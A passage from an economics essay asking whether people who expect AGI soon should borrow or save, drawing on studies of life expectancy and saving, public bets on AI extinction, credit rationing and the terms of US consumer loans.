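| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | −5.1% |

A person who thinks there is an 80% chance that everyone will be dead by 2031 should therefore borrow at the bank's rate even if she expects to be poor in every other future. Someone who expects abundance must also believe that she will get her share of it in time. One reason to think she might is an argument in *Hedging the Singularity* that an explosion in output would make redistribution much easier, because even a very wasteful system of transfers could make ordinary people better off. New products could keep money useful, but one commenter on the essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* guesses that most investors who expect AI to speed up their consumption growth would still expect an extra dollar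 to matter less.

A borrower can also limit the damage by keeping the debt small. If Nora had only $35,000 a year to live on, the payments on the $50,000 loan would leave her with about $22,800, and an extra dollar would be worth about three times as much to her as it is now. Payments on a $10,000 loan would leave her with $32,600, which is unpleasant but manageable. But if her break-even rate is below what the bank charges, she loses from the first dollar she borrows, and a smaller loan only reduces the loss.

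Borrowing to spend makes more sense if Nora expects a high chance of extinction before the debt is due, a quick and widely shared boom, or AI to make her job more valuable. She has more reason to save if she thinks AGI will come late, eliminate her salary, mainly benefit people who were already rich, or bring years of turmoil before the benefits arrive. Even if she were certain that AGI would arrive in 2029, her other beliefs could favour either choice.

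## Do people save less or borrow more when they expect a short or rich future?

The case for borrowing assumes that people who expect a short or rich future want more of their money now. Economists have tested this for a short future by studying people whose life expectancy changed because of, for example, a new medicine or a genetic test. Most of the evidence suggests that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner, but few of these studies measure debt, and none is about AI.

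### AIDS treatment in Malawi

The AIDS epidemic cut life expectancy in southern Africa by 14 years. Malawi's health ministry began giving out free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the disease, at nine clinics in June 2004, and nearly 300 clinics had them by the end of 2010. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* compared rural Malawians who lived near one of these clinics with those who lived farther away. In 2006, before the drugs reached the area, only 20% of the people in the study had any savings, and distance from the clinic made no difference. By 2010, living about 6 km closer raised the chance of having savings by 10 percentage points.

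The result also held among people who had tested negative for HIV, so it wasn't just that the drugs had made sick people well enough to save. People who lived 6 km closer came to expect about six more years of life. They also spent more on their children's education, although they weren't earning more.

Baranov and Kohler estimate that each extra year of expected life raised the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the same were true of Nora, and AGI were certain to kill everyone when it arrived. She could then expect to live about 7 more years instead of about 45. Her saving would fall by nearly 8% of her salary, or about $6,800 a year, whereas under the Euler equation she would borrow and spend about $13,500 in one year. The comparison is very rough, because it applies an estimate based on a six-year gain among subsistence farmers to a 38-year loss for a salaried worker. But it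 suggests that people may respond less strongly than the theory predicts.

In theory, expecting a longer life could raise or lower saving. People might save more for a longer retirement, or less because they expect more years of healthy work. HIV treatment may also have reduced the need to save for illness. Baranov and Kohler infer that people with HIV, who had the most to gain from treatment, drew down their savings while spending more on their children's education. Their study provides little evidence about debt, because these households had very limited access to credit.

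### An experiment that changed beliefs about other people

Chow and colleagues think studies of individual life expectancy are the best available evidence that extinction risk would raise interest rates. They also cite a second study from Malawi, in which researchers corrected people's pessimism about survival. Chow and colleagues report that higher life expectancy directly caused more investment in farming and livestock, but the study's later published results don't support that explanation.

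*Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in Malawi. Adults aged 45 and over in randomly chosen villages watched three videos about why Malawians were living longer, and saw the survival odds for people of their own age and sex. Surveys between 2006 and 2018 show that people in this group underestimated those odds. On average, they gave themselves a 46% to 58% chance of living another five years, when the true figure was 83% to 87%.

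A year later, people who had seen the videos rated a healthy person like themselves as about 4 percentage points more likely to survive five years than people in other villages did. But they were no more optimistic about their own survival. Ciancio and colleagues think this is because people know more about their own health than about other people's, and may also hold traditional beliefs about how long they will live.

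An earlier version of the paper, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (2020), reports that people who had seen the videos bought more tools, seeds, fertiliser and small livestock. These people didn't expect to live longer themselves, so Ciancio and colleagues guess that they expected other members of their household to live longer and benefit from the investment. If so, the experiment is evidence that people invest for their families, not that they save less because they expect to die.

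### Huntington's disease and college

The child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people with the same initial risk who did and didn't inherit the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy reduced college attendance by about 10%. According to Chow and colleagues, people who learned early that they carried the mutation were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

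This is a much larger response than the one in Malawi, but education is an unusual investment because a degree, unlike savings, can't be left to one's children. Many students borrow to pay for college, so expecting a short life could lead someone to take on less debt. If Nora wanted the $50,000 for a master's degree that would pay for itself over twenty years, her timelines would be a reason to turn down the loan.

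NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012) summarises another study by Oster and colleagues, which found that many people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid the test even when it is fairly cheap and highly accurate. Untested people also greatly underestimate their own risk. People who find the idea of extinction unbearable might similarly avoid thinking about AI, and would then have no reason to change how they save or borrow.

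### Pessimists and their credit cards

Of these studies, a survey by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) comes closest to measuring debt. In *YOLO*, they asked roughly 4,500 Americans aged 28 to 78 how likely they were to survive various numbers of years. Young people were too pessimistic and old people too optimistic. In a model of lifetime saving, these mistakes alone left the average person with about 26% less at retirement than accurate beliefs would have.

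People who were more pessimistic about their survival also saved less and relied more on credit cards. In an earlier version of the paper, Heimer and colleagues compare very pessimistic people with very optimistic ones, two standard deviations below and above the average. The pessimists had about a 13% chance of spending more than they earned each month, compared with 5% for the optimists, and a 40% chance of spending everything they earned, compared with 24%.

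The link runs in the direction the theory predicts, but the pessimism may not have caused the spending. Being ill or already deep in debt could easily make someone more pessimistic about the future. Heimer and colleagues found that the link between pessimism and saving remained after they accounted for income, education and financial literacy, but they are cautious about calling pessimism a cause. They thought it would be unethical to test this by changing people's beliefs. They did show half the respondents accurate survival statistics, but, much as in Malawi, this made little difference to what people believed about their own chances of survival.

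Fear of death alone also can't easily explain the size of the effect. In a 2015 version, Heimer and colleagues describe a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of surviving five years but thinks it is 92.8%. If he doesn't care what happens to his debts after he dies, and otherwise resembles Nora, this mistake raises his break-even real rate from about 0.1% to 1.5% a year, still far below the 17.5% Nora would pay on a credit card. A much more pessimistic respondent might find the card worth using, but most people who overspend on credit cards probably have other reasons.

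### When everyone expects to die together

If Nora died of an illness in 2029, her bank could collect what she owed from her estate before her family inherited anything, so the loan would be free only if she didn't care how much she left them. If AGI killed everyone, there would be no bank to repay and no heirs. People who expect to die early are therefore an imperfect guide to people who expect extinction, and may borrow less because they want to leave something behind.

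During the Cold War, some people expected a catastrophe that would kill their families too. Chow and colleagues mention a few papers that found that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but they consider this evidence severely limited. One problem is that people who feared a war may have differed from other people in other ways that affected their saving. Another is that many people might survive a nuclear war, so fear of one is also a reason to save as a precaution.

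Followers of the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping had beliefs much closer to Nora's. Camping predicted that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth for five months until the world ended. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May.

In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers really believed this. In the two weeks before the date, they offered 23 followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. They made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know when it will be. Each participant circled the amounts from $1 to $500 that they would wait for. A coin toss then decided whether the choice would count, and a random draw decided the amount on offer.

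The median Adventist was willing to wait four weeks for $7 rather than take $5 now. All but one of Camping's followers preferred the $5 even to $500 in four weeks, and the exception wanted $200 to wait. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, turning down $500 meant they saw less than a 7 in 500 chance that the world would carry on as normal, so they were at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Whether participants had a 50% or a 6% chance that their choice would count made no noticeable difference to what they chose.

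Anyone who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks should also be willing to borrow $5 and repay $500. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that people who expect the world to end will accept terrible terms to get money sooner. But the followers risked very little, because when 22 May came they had only missed out on a larger payment and owed nothing. Several told the researchers that they were making larger financial decisions because of the prophecy, like those in press reports of believers spending down their bank accounts or winding down their businesses, which people can do without a lender.

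The amounts were also too small to show what interest people would pay on a large loan. The median Adventist wanted 40% more for waiting four weeks, and few people would borrow $50,000 at that rate. Augenblick and colleagues note that rates this high are normal in laboratory studies of patience.

Nora's beliefs would hardly have changed the amount she asked for in this experiment. If she had thought there was a 50% chance that money would become worthless on 21 May, and was otherwise like the median Adventist, she would have asked for $14. But she spreads her 50% over five years, which gives about a 1% chance of AGI in any four weeks, so she would have asked for about $7.08. Camping's followers were nearly certain and had an exact date, so their choices are weak evidence about what people will do when they are unsure and the date keeps moving.

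### Expecting to be rich

Medical students borrow heavily and expect to repay their loans from much higher salaries, as an optimist about AGI would like to do. But they usually have to borrow to become doctors at all, so their debts don't show that expecting to be rich makes people want to spend more today. A better test would be whether people borrow against a large inheritance when they learn that they will receive it in five years, whatever they do in the meantime.

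In a related experiment in Ethiopia, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) showed people in remote villages documentaries about others from similar communities who had escaped poverty through their own efforts. Five years later, households that had seen the films were investing more in farming, their children's education and other assets. Bernard and colleagues think the films raised people's aspirations.

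The films the villagers watched were about people who had worked their way out of poverty, so viewers had good reason to think a better future depended on what they did now. If they had expected to become richer whatever they did, consumption smoothing would have given them a reason to invest less and spend more. Nora might respond as the villagers did if, like the households in Maresca's 2025 model, she expected her share of the gains to depend on what she already owned.

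## End-of-the-world bets are loans

Augenblick and colleagues could test Camping's followers because the $5 came before the date of the prophecy. A bet on extinction also has to pay the believer before the predicted date. Suppose an optimist offers Nora an ordinary bet, in which she gets $100 if AI has killed everyone by 2030 and pays $100 if it hasn't. She could lose $100 but never collect, because if she were right, nobody would be left to pay her.

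A bet on the arrival of AGI has a milder form of the same problem. In *Betting Thread* (Amandango, 2020), a LessWrong page for bets, Kokotajlo offered to bet on his timelines but asked for small stakes because he didn't expect money to matter much if he won.

Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist gets money today and pays back more on an agreed date if people are still around. If the world ends before then, she has at least had the use of the money.

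### The same cash flows

The blog post *Loans are bets on doom* gives an example in which the optimist pays the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist pays back $200 in ten years if the world hasn't ended. A bank that lent $100 at 7.18% a year and collected all principal and interest after ten years would pay and receive the same sums on the same dates. Unlike the bet, the loan contract doesn't cancel the debt if the world ends, but no bank could collect after extinction.

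In 2017, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the first such bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. His own answer was that two prominent people were putting their predictions on record, and that without the public debate the bet was just a loan.

Some prepaid bets aren't loans, because the recipient doesn't have to repay the money in every future where people survive. A reader of Caplan (2017) with the username "entirelyuseless" reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. If nobody ever builds such an AI, Yudkowsky owes nothing.

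### Three bets and their interest rates

In each of the three public bets on AI extinction, the pessimist must repay twice what she received, adjusted for inflation. The implied real interest rate is therefore 2^(1/T) − 1, where T is the length of the bet in years.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive | Due | Length in years | Implied real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 12.96 | 5.5% |
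| Grilo and Colbourn, June 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 3.67 | 20.8% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 3.70 | 20.6% |

Caplan worked out the 5.5% himself and described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that rate, since otherwise he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Under the terms, Yudkowsky has to pay if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would owe the $200 even after a catastrophe that killed almost everyone.

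The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive, and warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

In 2024, Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom, and his median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo sent the €10,000 directly to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo or a charity of Grilo's choice, which at the time was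 The Humane League, an animal welfare group.

Caplan (2026) announced the third bet on 21 April, and counting from that date, its real interest rate is 20.6% a year. With 3% inflation, the nominal rate is about 24%, more than the 21% Nora would pay on a credit card. Caplan called the bet a much better deal for him than the first, because he would double his money in under four years instead of nearly thirteen. He added that pessimists should also like it better, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

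That depends on how much more worried they have become. A pessimist who isn't impatient and expects her income to stay the same breaks even on any of these bets if she sees a 50% chance of extinction before the due date. That is a risk of about 5% a year over thirteen years, or about 17% a year over 3.7 years. She should therefore prefer the 2026 terms only if she thinks the yearly risk has more than tripled.

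Nora's risk of 13% a year falls between the two. On a bet like Grilo's, she would get $10,000 now and owe $20,000 in 44 months, with a 60% chance of having to pay. She would repay $12,000 on average, which is more than she received, so she should refuse. On a thirteen-year bet with the 2017 terms, she would repay only about $3,300 on average, because she thinks there is a 17% chance that the debt will fall due.

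### Spend the money or keep it

A pessimist who likes the odds still has to decide what to do with the money, and readers of Grilo's post debated this at length. Zach Stein-Perlman thought such a bet "can't possibly be good" for the pessimist unless she plans to spend all her money before the debt is due, or expects very high returns on her investments. Another reader, citing Yudkowsky, argued that Colbourn would do better to donate the money himself than to lock up twice as much to receive it.

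The argument about locking money up is correct. Suppose Nora takes $10,000 and immediately sets aside enough to repay $20,000. Even if her savings earned 5% a year after inflation, the long-run average for global shares that Grilo uses, she would have to put away about $16,700, leaving her with $6,700 less to spend before the due date than if she had turned the bet down. She would be worse off whether or not the world ends, so no probability of extinction makes the bet worthwhile.

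Nora could instead spend the $10,000 and repay out of her salary. One reader suggested that this would make sense for someone who expected to earn the money by working, but not for someone living off investments. The result depends heavily on when she starts saving. If she saves $455 a month from the beginning, and the chance of extinction over the 44 months is 50%, she will on average have saved about $14,400 by the time the world ends or the debt falls due. To break even, she would need to think extinction was about 80% likely, ignoring interest on her savings.

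If she could repay the whole $20,000 from her earnings in the final year, a 50% chance of extinction would be enough to justify borrowing the first dollar, but not the full amount. With a σ of 1 and $70,000 a year to live on, spending an extra $10,000 now and $20,000 less in the year of repayment is worthwhile only if extinction is at least 60% likely. So future earnings answer the objection only for someone who is quite sure of extinction and willing to leave repayment until the last moment.

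Such a person is a risky borrower. A commenter called Sam told Caplan in 2017 that Yudkowsky's credit risk was probably related to his devotion to the idea that AI would end the world. The more convinced a pessimist is, the less reason she has to keep anything for repayment, and a lender who gets nothing until the due date finds out late whether she can repay. After thirty months, Nora's bank would have collected about $30,400 on its $50,000 loan, while an optimist who made a bet with her would have collected nothing.

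Sasha, who commented on Grilo's post, thought a pessimist expecting the end within four years might rationally spend everything and deal with the damage to their reputation if they survived. Sasha therefore doubted that anyone could rationally accept such a bet with the pessimist in good faith. Colbourn had already written that making such a bet without planning to pay would suit only an "immoral sociopath". He replied to Sasha that people "burning the commons for short term gain" were the reason AI had become so dangerous.

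Grilo had allowed for default. Shares might have turned €10,000 into about €12,000 over the same period, so he needed to receive only 60% of the €20,000 to do as well, and he expected to get about 90% of the benefit. By the same measure, Caplan needed about 94% of the repayment from Yudkowsky, because thirteen years of 5% growth would have nearly doubled his money. Much of the 21% that Colbourn agreed to pay can therefore be seen as compensation for the risk that he wouldn't pay. The 21% isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction, which Grilo considered negligible.

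Colbourn and his would-be opponents looked for ways to guarantee payment, but most of the options again required locking money up. A trusted third party could hold the repayment, but Colbourn couldn't use it in the meantime. Automated contracts backed by cryptocurrency would have required him to lock up far more than he owed. Pledging his rental house would have avoided this, as he didn't plan to spend its value, but he had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. In the end he mostly offered his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake.

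### When money now is worth more than twice as much

Colbourn's main defence was that PauseAI could do far more with a sum of money in 2024 than with twice that sum in 2028. He would then gain even if he were certain to repay. For example, if he valued €1 given to PauseAI in 2024 as highly as €3 given at the end of 2027, the €10,000 would be worth €30,000 to him in later money and cost him at most €20,000.

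This shows that the bet can be better than doing nothing, but not that it was a good way to raise €10,000. The table compares three ways of raising the money, assuming that the world survives and that inflation is 3% a year.

| Source of €10,000 in 2024 | Cost when the debt would fall due, in 2024 money |
|---|---|
| Selling shares that would have earned 5% a year after inflation | €12,000 |
| Borrowing on the terms Stein-Perlman suggested | €13,300 |
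| Betting with Grilo | €20,000 |

If the world ends, none of the three options costs anything afterwards, so the bet is the worst of them regardless of what Colbourn believes about AI or how much PauseAI could do with the money. It is also the worst option for Nora. If she wants to spend $10,000 before the world ends, she can sell a sixth of her fund and will be about $8,000 better off in 2030 than if she had made the bet.

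But the first row changes if Colbourn's investments do unusually well. He held start-up shares and cryptocurrency, and expected them to more than double by the due date in futures where people survive. Selling €10,000 of them would then have cost him over €20,000, so the bet would have been cheaper than selling. These beliefs would make the bet rational for Colbourn, although one reader had declared that no beliefs could. They have little to do with extinction, since an investor who thought AI was perfectly safe and expected the same returns would also want to borrow at 21%. Stein-Perlman had made the same distinction, describing this as a bet on high returns and "not really on doom".

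### Why not go to a bank?

Stein-Perlman's other objection was that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years. Under the bet he would owe roughly €22,300, assuming 3% inflation. Stein-Perlman thought the market for four-year personal loans was in effect the market for this bet, and that Grilo's price was far too high. He also pointed out that if Colbourn couldn't afford to donate €10,000 of his own, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn could pay in four years.

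In 2020 Kokotajlo preferred a low-interest loan even to a bet that paid him up front. He is right about bets at 21%, but the repayment schedule also matters to someone with short timelines. An ordinary bank loan is repaid in instalments, while a bet defers all repayment. Given Nora's beliefs, her bank loan at 4.9% has an expected cost of about $8,200 for every $10,000 she borrows, compared with $3,300 for the 2017 bet at 5.5%.

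Deferring repayment can make up for a 21% interest rate, but only for someone extremely pessimistic. Suppose the alternative to Grilo's bet is a loan on Nora's terms, repaid in instalments over five years at 8%. For a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction before the bet falls due, the expected cost is €7,300 for the loan and €10,000 for the bet. The bet becomes cheaper if she puts that chance above about 75%. Colbourn put it at around 50%, or at one point "maybe 60%".

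Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but worried that the rate might rise above 15% and that he might lose his collateral. He thought this wasn't much better than the bet, although even at 15% throughout he would have owed about €16,700, compared with €22,300 under the bet. Grilo advised borrowing from banks until their terms were as bad as those of the available bets, and then using both. This advice is sound for anyone who still wants to borrow more at 21%.

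Colbourn's main stated reason for betting was publicity. He wanted to show how serious he was, and hoped that people who were sure AI was safe would put up their own money. He thought €10,000 would attract attention that Caplan's $100 hadn't, and offered to bet up to $250,000. He would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI developed faster, because Grilo belonged to the same effective altruism community and was broadly a friend. One reader agreed that a bank loan would have done much less for his cause.

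By the figures in the table, if the world survives, Colbourn pays about €6,700 more than he would have on Stein-Perlman's loan. He thought survival was about 50% likely, so the publicity needed to be worth only about €3,300 to him to make up the difference. He may well have got that much from the long argument under Grilo's post. But a bet shows less about someone's beliefs when they accept poor terms for publicity. Two readers complained about this, and one thought it slightly bad to present such a bet as a test of beliefs when the real return was publicity. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money.

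Kokotajlo wanted knowledge and help more than money, so under his forum name, kokotajlod, he proposed a prepaid bet in labour instead of dollars. Someone with longer timelines would spend part of their working hours for five years on projects he chose. In return, he would spend the same share of his hours on their projects for the rest of his life. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turned it down, guessing that he would achieve ten to a hundred times less on research that didn't excite him. Money is easier to borrow because the lender doesn't care how the borrower spends it.

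### Would sincere pessimists borrow massively?

Caplan thinks sincere pessimists would obviously borrow massive amounts. He also notes that for nine years nobody but Yudkowsky tried to make the bet, although Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples".

The shortage of takers proves very little. The same terms have become more expensive every year since 2017 because the repayment date hasn't moved. By April 2026, anyone who could borrow from a bank or sell some shares had good reason to refuse, even if they fully agreed with Yudkowsky. The bets that people did accept don't prove much about sincerity either, because the sums were trivial relative to the bettors' incomes, as a reader named Silas Barta complained in 2017.

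Caplan's broader claim about borrowing is stronger, because ordinary loans are much cheaper than his bet. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within five years should want to borrow at 4.9%, unless she expects to be much poorer if she survives. But she shouldn't want to borrow massively. In the earlier example, Nora's best loan was about $13,500, or roughly ten weeks' spending. If she thought extinction was 90% likely, her best loan would rise to about $43,800, but if she survived, she would have only $14,400 to live on in the year she repaid it. Caplan's "massively" fits people who are nearly certain and have a date in mind, as Camping's followers did, but not Colbourn, whose estimate is 50% or 60%.

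A pessimist with savings should also spend those before she borrows, since giving up a 5% return costs less than borrowing at 21%, and usually less than borrowing from a bank. Caplan would miss her if he looked only for debt, because she might instead have stopped paying into her pension or cut her working hours. Or, like Colbourn, she might prefer to spend the money on trying to prevent the catastrophe.

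Caplan's challenge does have force against a narrower group. Someone who says there is a 90% chance that everyone will be dead by 2030, but keeps saving for a retirement in the 2050s and would turn down a cheap long-term loan, needs to explain why. She might have children to provide for if she is wrong, she might already have everything she wants to buy, or she might not believe the 90%.

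## What lenders will offer: credit limits, collateral and maturities

Lenders rarely offer large, cheap loans with nothing to repay for ten years. The ideal loan for someone with Nora's beliefs would be large, unsecured and fixed-rate, with everything due in one sum after AGI had probably arrived. If she borrowed $200,000 from her bank on these terms at 8%, she would owe about $432,000 in December 2036. But she sees a 75% chance that AGI will have arrived by then and made repayment costless, so her expected cost would be only about $80,000 in today's money.

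The loan officer would see that Nora earns $90,000 a year and would have to repay almost five times that on a single day. To save that much from her salary, she would have to put aside about $3,600 a month for ten years, nearly half her pay before tax, ignoring interest on the savings. The bank would receive no instalments in the meantime and would have no house to sell if she didn't pay.

### Why offering a higher interest rate doesn't help

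Nora could offer to pay a higher interest rate. Even at 12%, a ten-year loan with a single repayment would have an expected cost of $5,800 for every $10,000 borrowed, compared with $8,200 for the five-year loan her bank has offered at 8%. In 1981 the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why a bank might still refuse her. In their model, banks lend to some applicants and turn away others who would pay a higher rate, a practice called credit rationing.

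A higher interest rate drives away careful borrowers who intend to repay. It matters much less to people who doubt they will have to, so the bank ends up with a worse group of borrowers, a problem called adverse selection. A higher rate also encourages the remaining borrowers to take bigger risks with the money, because they keep the gains while the bank bears much of the loss. Above a certain rate, further increases therefore reduce the bank's earnings.

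Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $10,000 and repay it in one sum after five years. Eighty of them always repay but won't accept a rate above 10%. The other twenty expect AGI and would pay 14%, but if AGI doesn't arrive, only half of them will have the money. If the bank lends to everyone at 10% and AGI doesn't arrive, it collects about $14,500 per loan on average, a return of 7.7% a year. At 14%, only the twenty believers want to borrow, and the bank collects about $9,600 for each $10,000 it lends. The bank does better by keeping the rate at 10% and turning some people away.

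Nora's eagerness to pay 12% would therefore count against her. The bank can't easily tell someone who expects AGI from someone who is about to lose her job or file for bankruptcy, and all three like loans with nothing due for ten years. Asking for collateral helps, but Stiglitz and Weiss showed that it can backfire, because people with a lot to pledge may have become rich by taking risks and may do the same with the bank's money.

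US mortgage lending looks much as the theory predicts. Lenders have recently made almost no mortgages to people with credit scores below 620 and few to people below 660, while a large majority have gone to people above 760 (McBride 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*). If price alone decided who could borrow, people with poor scores would pay very high rates instead of going without. But this is only partial evidence for Stiglitz and Weiss, because regulation has also made lenders stricter since the 2000s housing bubble.

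### Income counts for more than wealth

Lenders decide how much to lend mostly by looking at income. They divide an applicant's monthly debt payments by her monthly pay before tax to get her debt-to-income ratio. Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders, generally won't buy a mortgage if the borrower's ratio is above 50%, and many lenders set limits well below that. Since 2014, US rules have also required mortgage lenders to check that a borrower can repay from income or from assets other than the house.

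Nora earns $7,500 a month. A $400,000 mortgage at the average rate in December 2026 would cost her about $2,720 a month, and property tax and insurance might add $600, which would bring her debt-to-income ratio to 44%. If she had already taken the bank's $50,000 loan, its monthly payments of $1,014 would raise the ratio to 58%, and most lenders would refuse her the mortgage, which is larger and suits her much better.

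Her $60,000 fund would hardly help. Some lenders count savings as income by spreading them over the life of the loan, but $60,000 over thirty years comes to $167 a month.

When a reader suggested that Greg Colbourn borrow against his rental house instead of betting, Colbourn replied that he had already applied for a mortgage on it and failed. His only income was a small, irregular amount from Airbnb guests, and he complained that banks don't care if an applicant has millions in assets.

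Banks have reason to rely on a borrower's salary more than her savings. She can spend her savings the day after she signs, and if she expects the world to end, she has a good reason to. A salary arrives every month, when the instalments fall due, and in many places a court can order an employer to hand over part of it. But relying on salary is a problem for people with short timelines who want to borrow so that they can stop working.

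### The loans on offer

The table below lists the main ways an American household can borrow. The rates for cards, personal loans and cars are averages for August 2026 from the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* (2026). The mortgage rate is the early December average from the Associated Press's *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (2026). Congress set the rate on new federal loans for graduate students at the yield on 10-year government bonds each May plus 3.6 percentage points. With a yield of about 5.1%, as reported in Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Mostly Hold Steady* (2026), the rate would be 8.7%.

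| Loan | Interest rate | Usual size limit | Usual maturity | Collateral | Principal still owed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 21.19% | The card's limit, often under $30,000 | None | None | About 55% with minimum payments |
| Personal loan | 11.90% over two years | $50,000 to $100,000 | 2 to 7 years | None | 0% if the loan lasts five years or less |
| Car loan | 7.54% over five years, 7.17% over six | The price of the car | 5 to 7 years | Car | 0% on a five-year loan, 20% on a six-year loan |
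| Federal student loan for a master's degree | About 8.7% | $20,500 a year, $100,000 in all | 10 to 25 years | None | About 80% on a 15-year plan |
| 30-year mortgage | 7.21% | $855,400 in most areas | 30 years | House | 94% |
| Home-equity line | Floating | 80% to 85% of the home's value, minus the mortgage | 20 to 30 years | House | Up to 100% |
| Interest-only mortgage | Usually above an ordinary mortgage | Set by each lender | 30 years, with interest only for up to 10 | House | 100% |
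| Balloon mortgage | Set by each lender | Set by each lender | 5 to 10 years | House | About 94%, all due at once on a five-year loan |

The credit card figure assumes the borrower pays the interest plus 1% of the balance each month, which is a common minimum. A home-equity line lets an owner borrow against the part of her home she owns outright, often paying only interest for the first ten years. A balloon mortgage has the monthly payments of a much longer loan, followed by one large payment at the end.

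These rates are mostly higher than the round figures used for Nora's break-even calculation. With 3% inflation, the chance of AGI within five years needed to justify borrowing rises from 13% to 18% for a mortgage, and from 21% to 34% for a personal loan at the Federal Reserve's average rate. Nora's 50% still exceeds both, and her bank's offer of 8% is below that average.

From 2027, Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac can buy mortgages of up to $855,400, or as much as $1,283,100 in expensive areas, according to *FHFA Announces Baseline Conforming Loan Limit Will Increase to $855,400 in 2027* (McBride, 2026). Banks may lend more at their own risk. Fannie and Freddie guarantee investors against default on the loans they buy, which is much of the reason an ordinary worker can borrow several times her salary for thirty years at a fixed rate. Nobody offers investors a similar guarantee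 on loans to fund a year off work.

### How much a borrower still owes after five years

A borrower repays a long loan slowly at first, because each payment must cover the interest on everything she still owes before it reduces the debt. On a $400,000 thirty-year mortgage at 6.5%, somewhat below the current average rate, the monthly payment is $2,528. In the first month, $2,167 of this is interest, and only about $362 reduces the debt. After five years, the borrower has paid about $151,700, of which $126,100 was interest, and still owes about $374,400, or 94% of what she borrowed.

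On a five-year personal loan, Nora would owe nothing by then, but she would have had to pay far more each month. If her bank were willing to lend her $400,000 over five years at 8%, she would pay about $8,110 a month, which is more than her monthly salary.

The next table gives Nora's expected cost, in today's money, for each $10,000 she borrows. It assumes 3% inflation and, as before, that payments due after AGI arrives would cost her nothing.

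| Loan | Interest rate | Expected cost per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year personal loan | 11.90% | $9,500 |
| Her bank's five-year loan | 8% | $8,200 |
| Six-year car loan | 7.17% | $7,700 |
| 15-year mortgage | 6.5% | $5,700 |
| 30-year mortgage | 7.21% | $4,800 |

An average personal loan would bring Nora almost no benefit, because she would pay a high rate and would probably have repaid everything before AGI arrived. Maturity matters so much to her that she should prefer the 30-year mortgage to the 15-year one, even though the Associated Press puts the average rate on a 15-year loan 0.7 points lower. Most homeowners who can afford the larger payments save a lot of interest with the shorter loan, but Nora expects never to make most of the later payments on the 30-year loan.

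The specialised mortgages would add very little for her because an ordinary 30-year mortgage already postpones nearly all of the repayment. On $400,000 at 7.21%, paying only interest would reduce her monthly payment by about $315. If the lender charged half a percentage point more in interest for an interest-only loan, she would save less than $150 a month.

A balloon mortgage could be much worse for her. If it fell due in December 2031 and AGI hadn't arrived, she would have to pay about $377,000 or persuade a lender to refinance it. She might manage that if she still had her job, but she could have lost it to AI by then.

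### A mortgage buys a house

Nora wants money to spend, but a mortgage lender pays the seller of the house, so the loan frees up cash for her only if it replaces money of her own that she would have put into the house. Suppose someone with $500,000 in savings is buying a $500,000 home. If she borrows $400,000 instead of paying outright, she keeps $400,000 of her savings to spend before AGI arrives.

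Nora has $60,000 in savings, so a mortgage could free at most that much for her. If she was going to buy a house anyway, she could put down $20,000 instead of $60,000 and keep the other $40,000. Her lender would probably make her pay for mortgage insurance, and her monthly payments would be higher. If she wasn't going to buy, the $400,000 mortgage would give her a house but no extra spending money.

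Homeowners have more options. They can replace their mortgage with a larger one and keep the difference, or open a home-equity line. An owner with a low fixed rate from 2021 is usually better off with the home-equity line, because a new mortgage would raise the rate on her whole mortgage balance. She still needs enough income to qualify.

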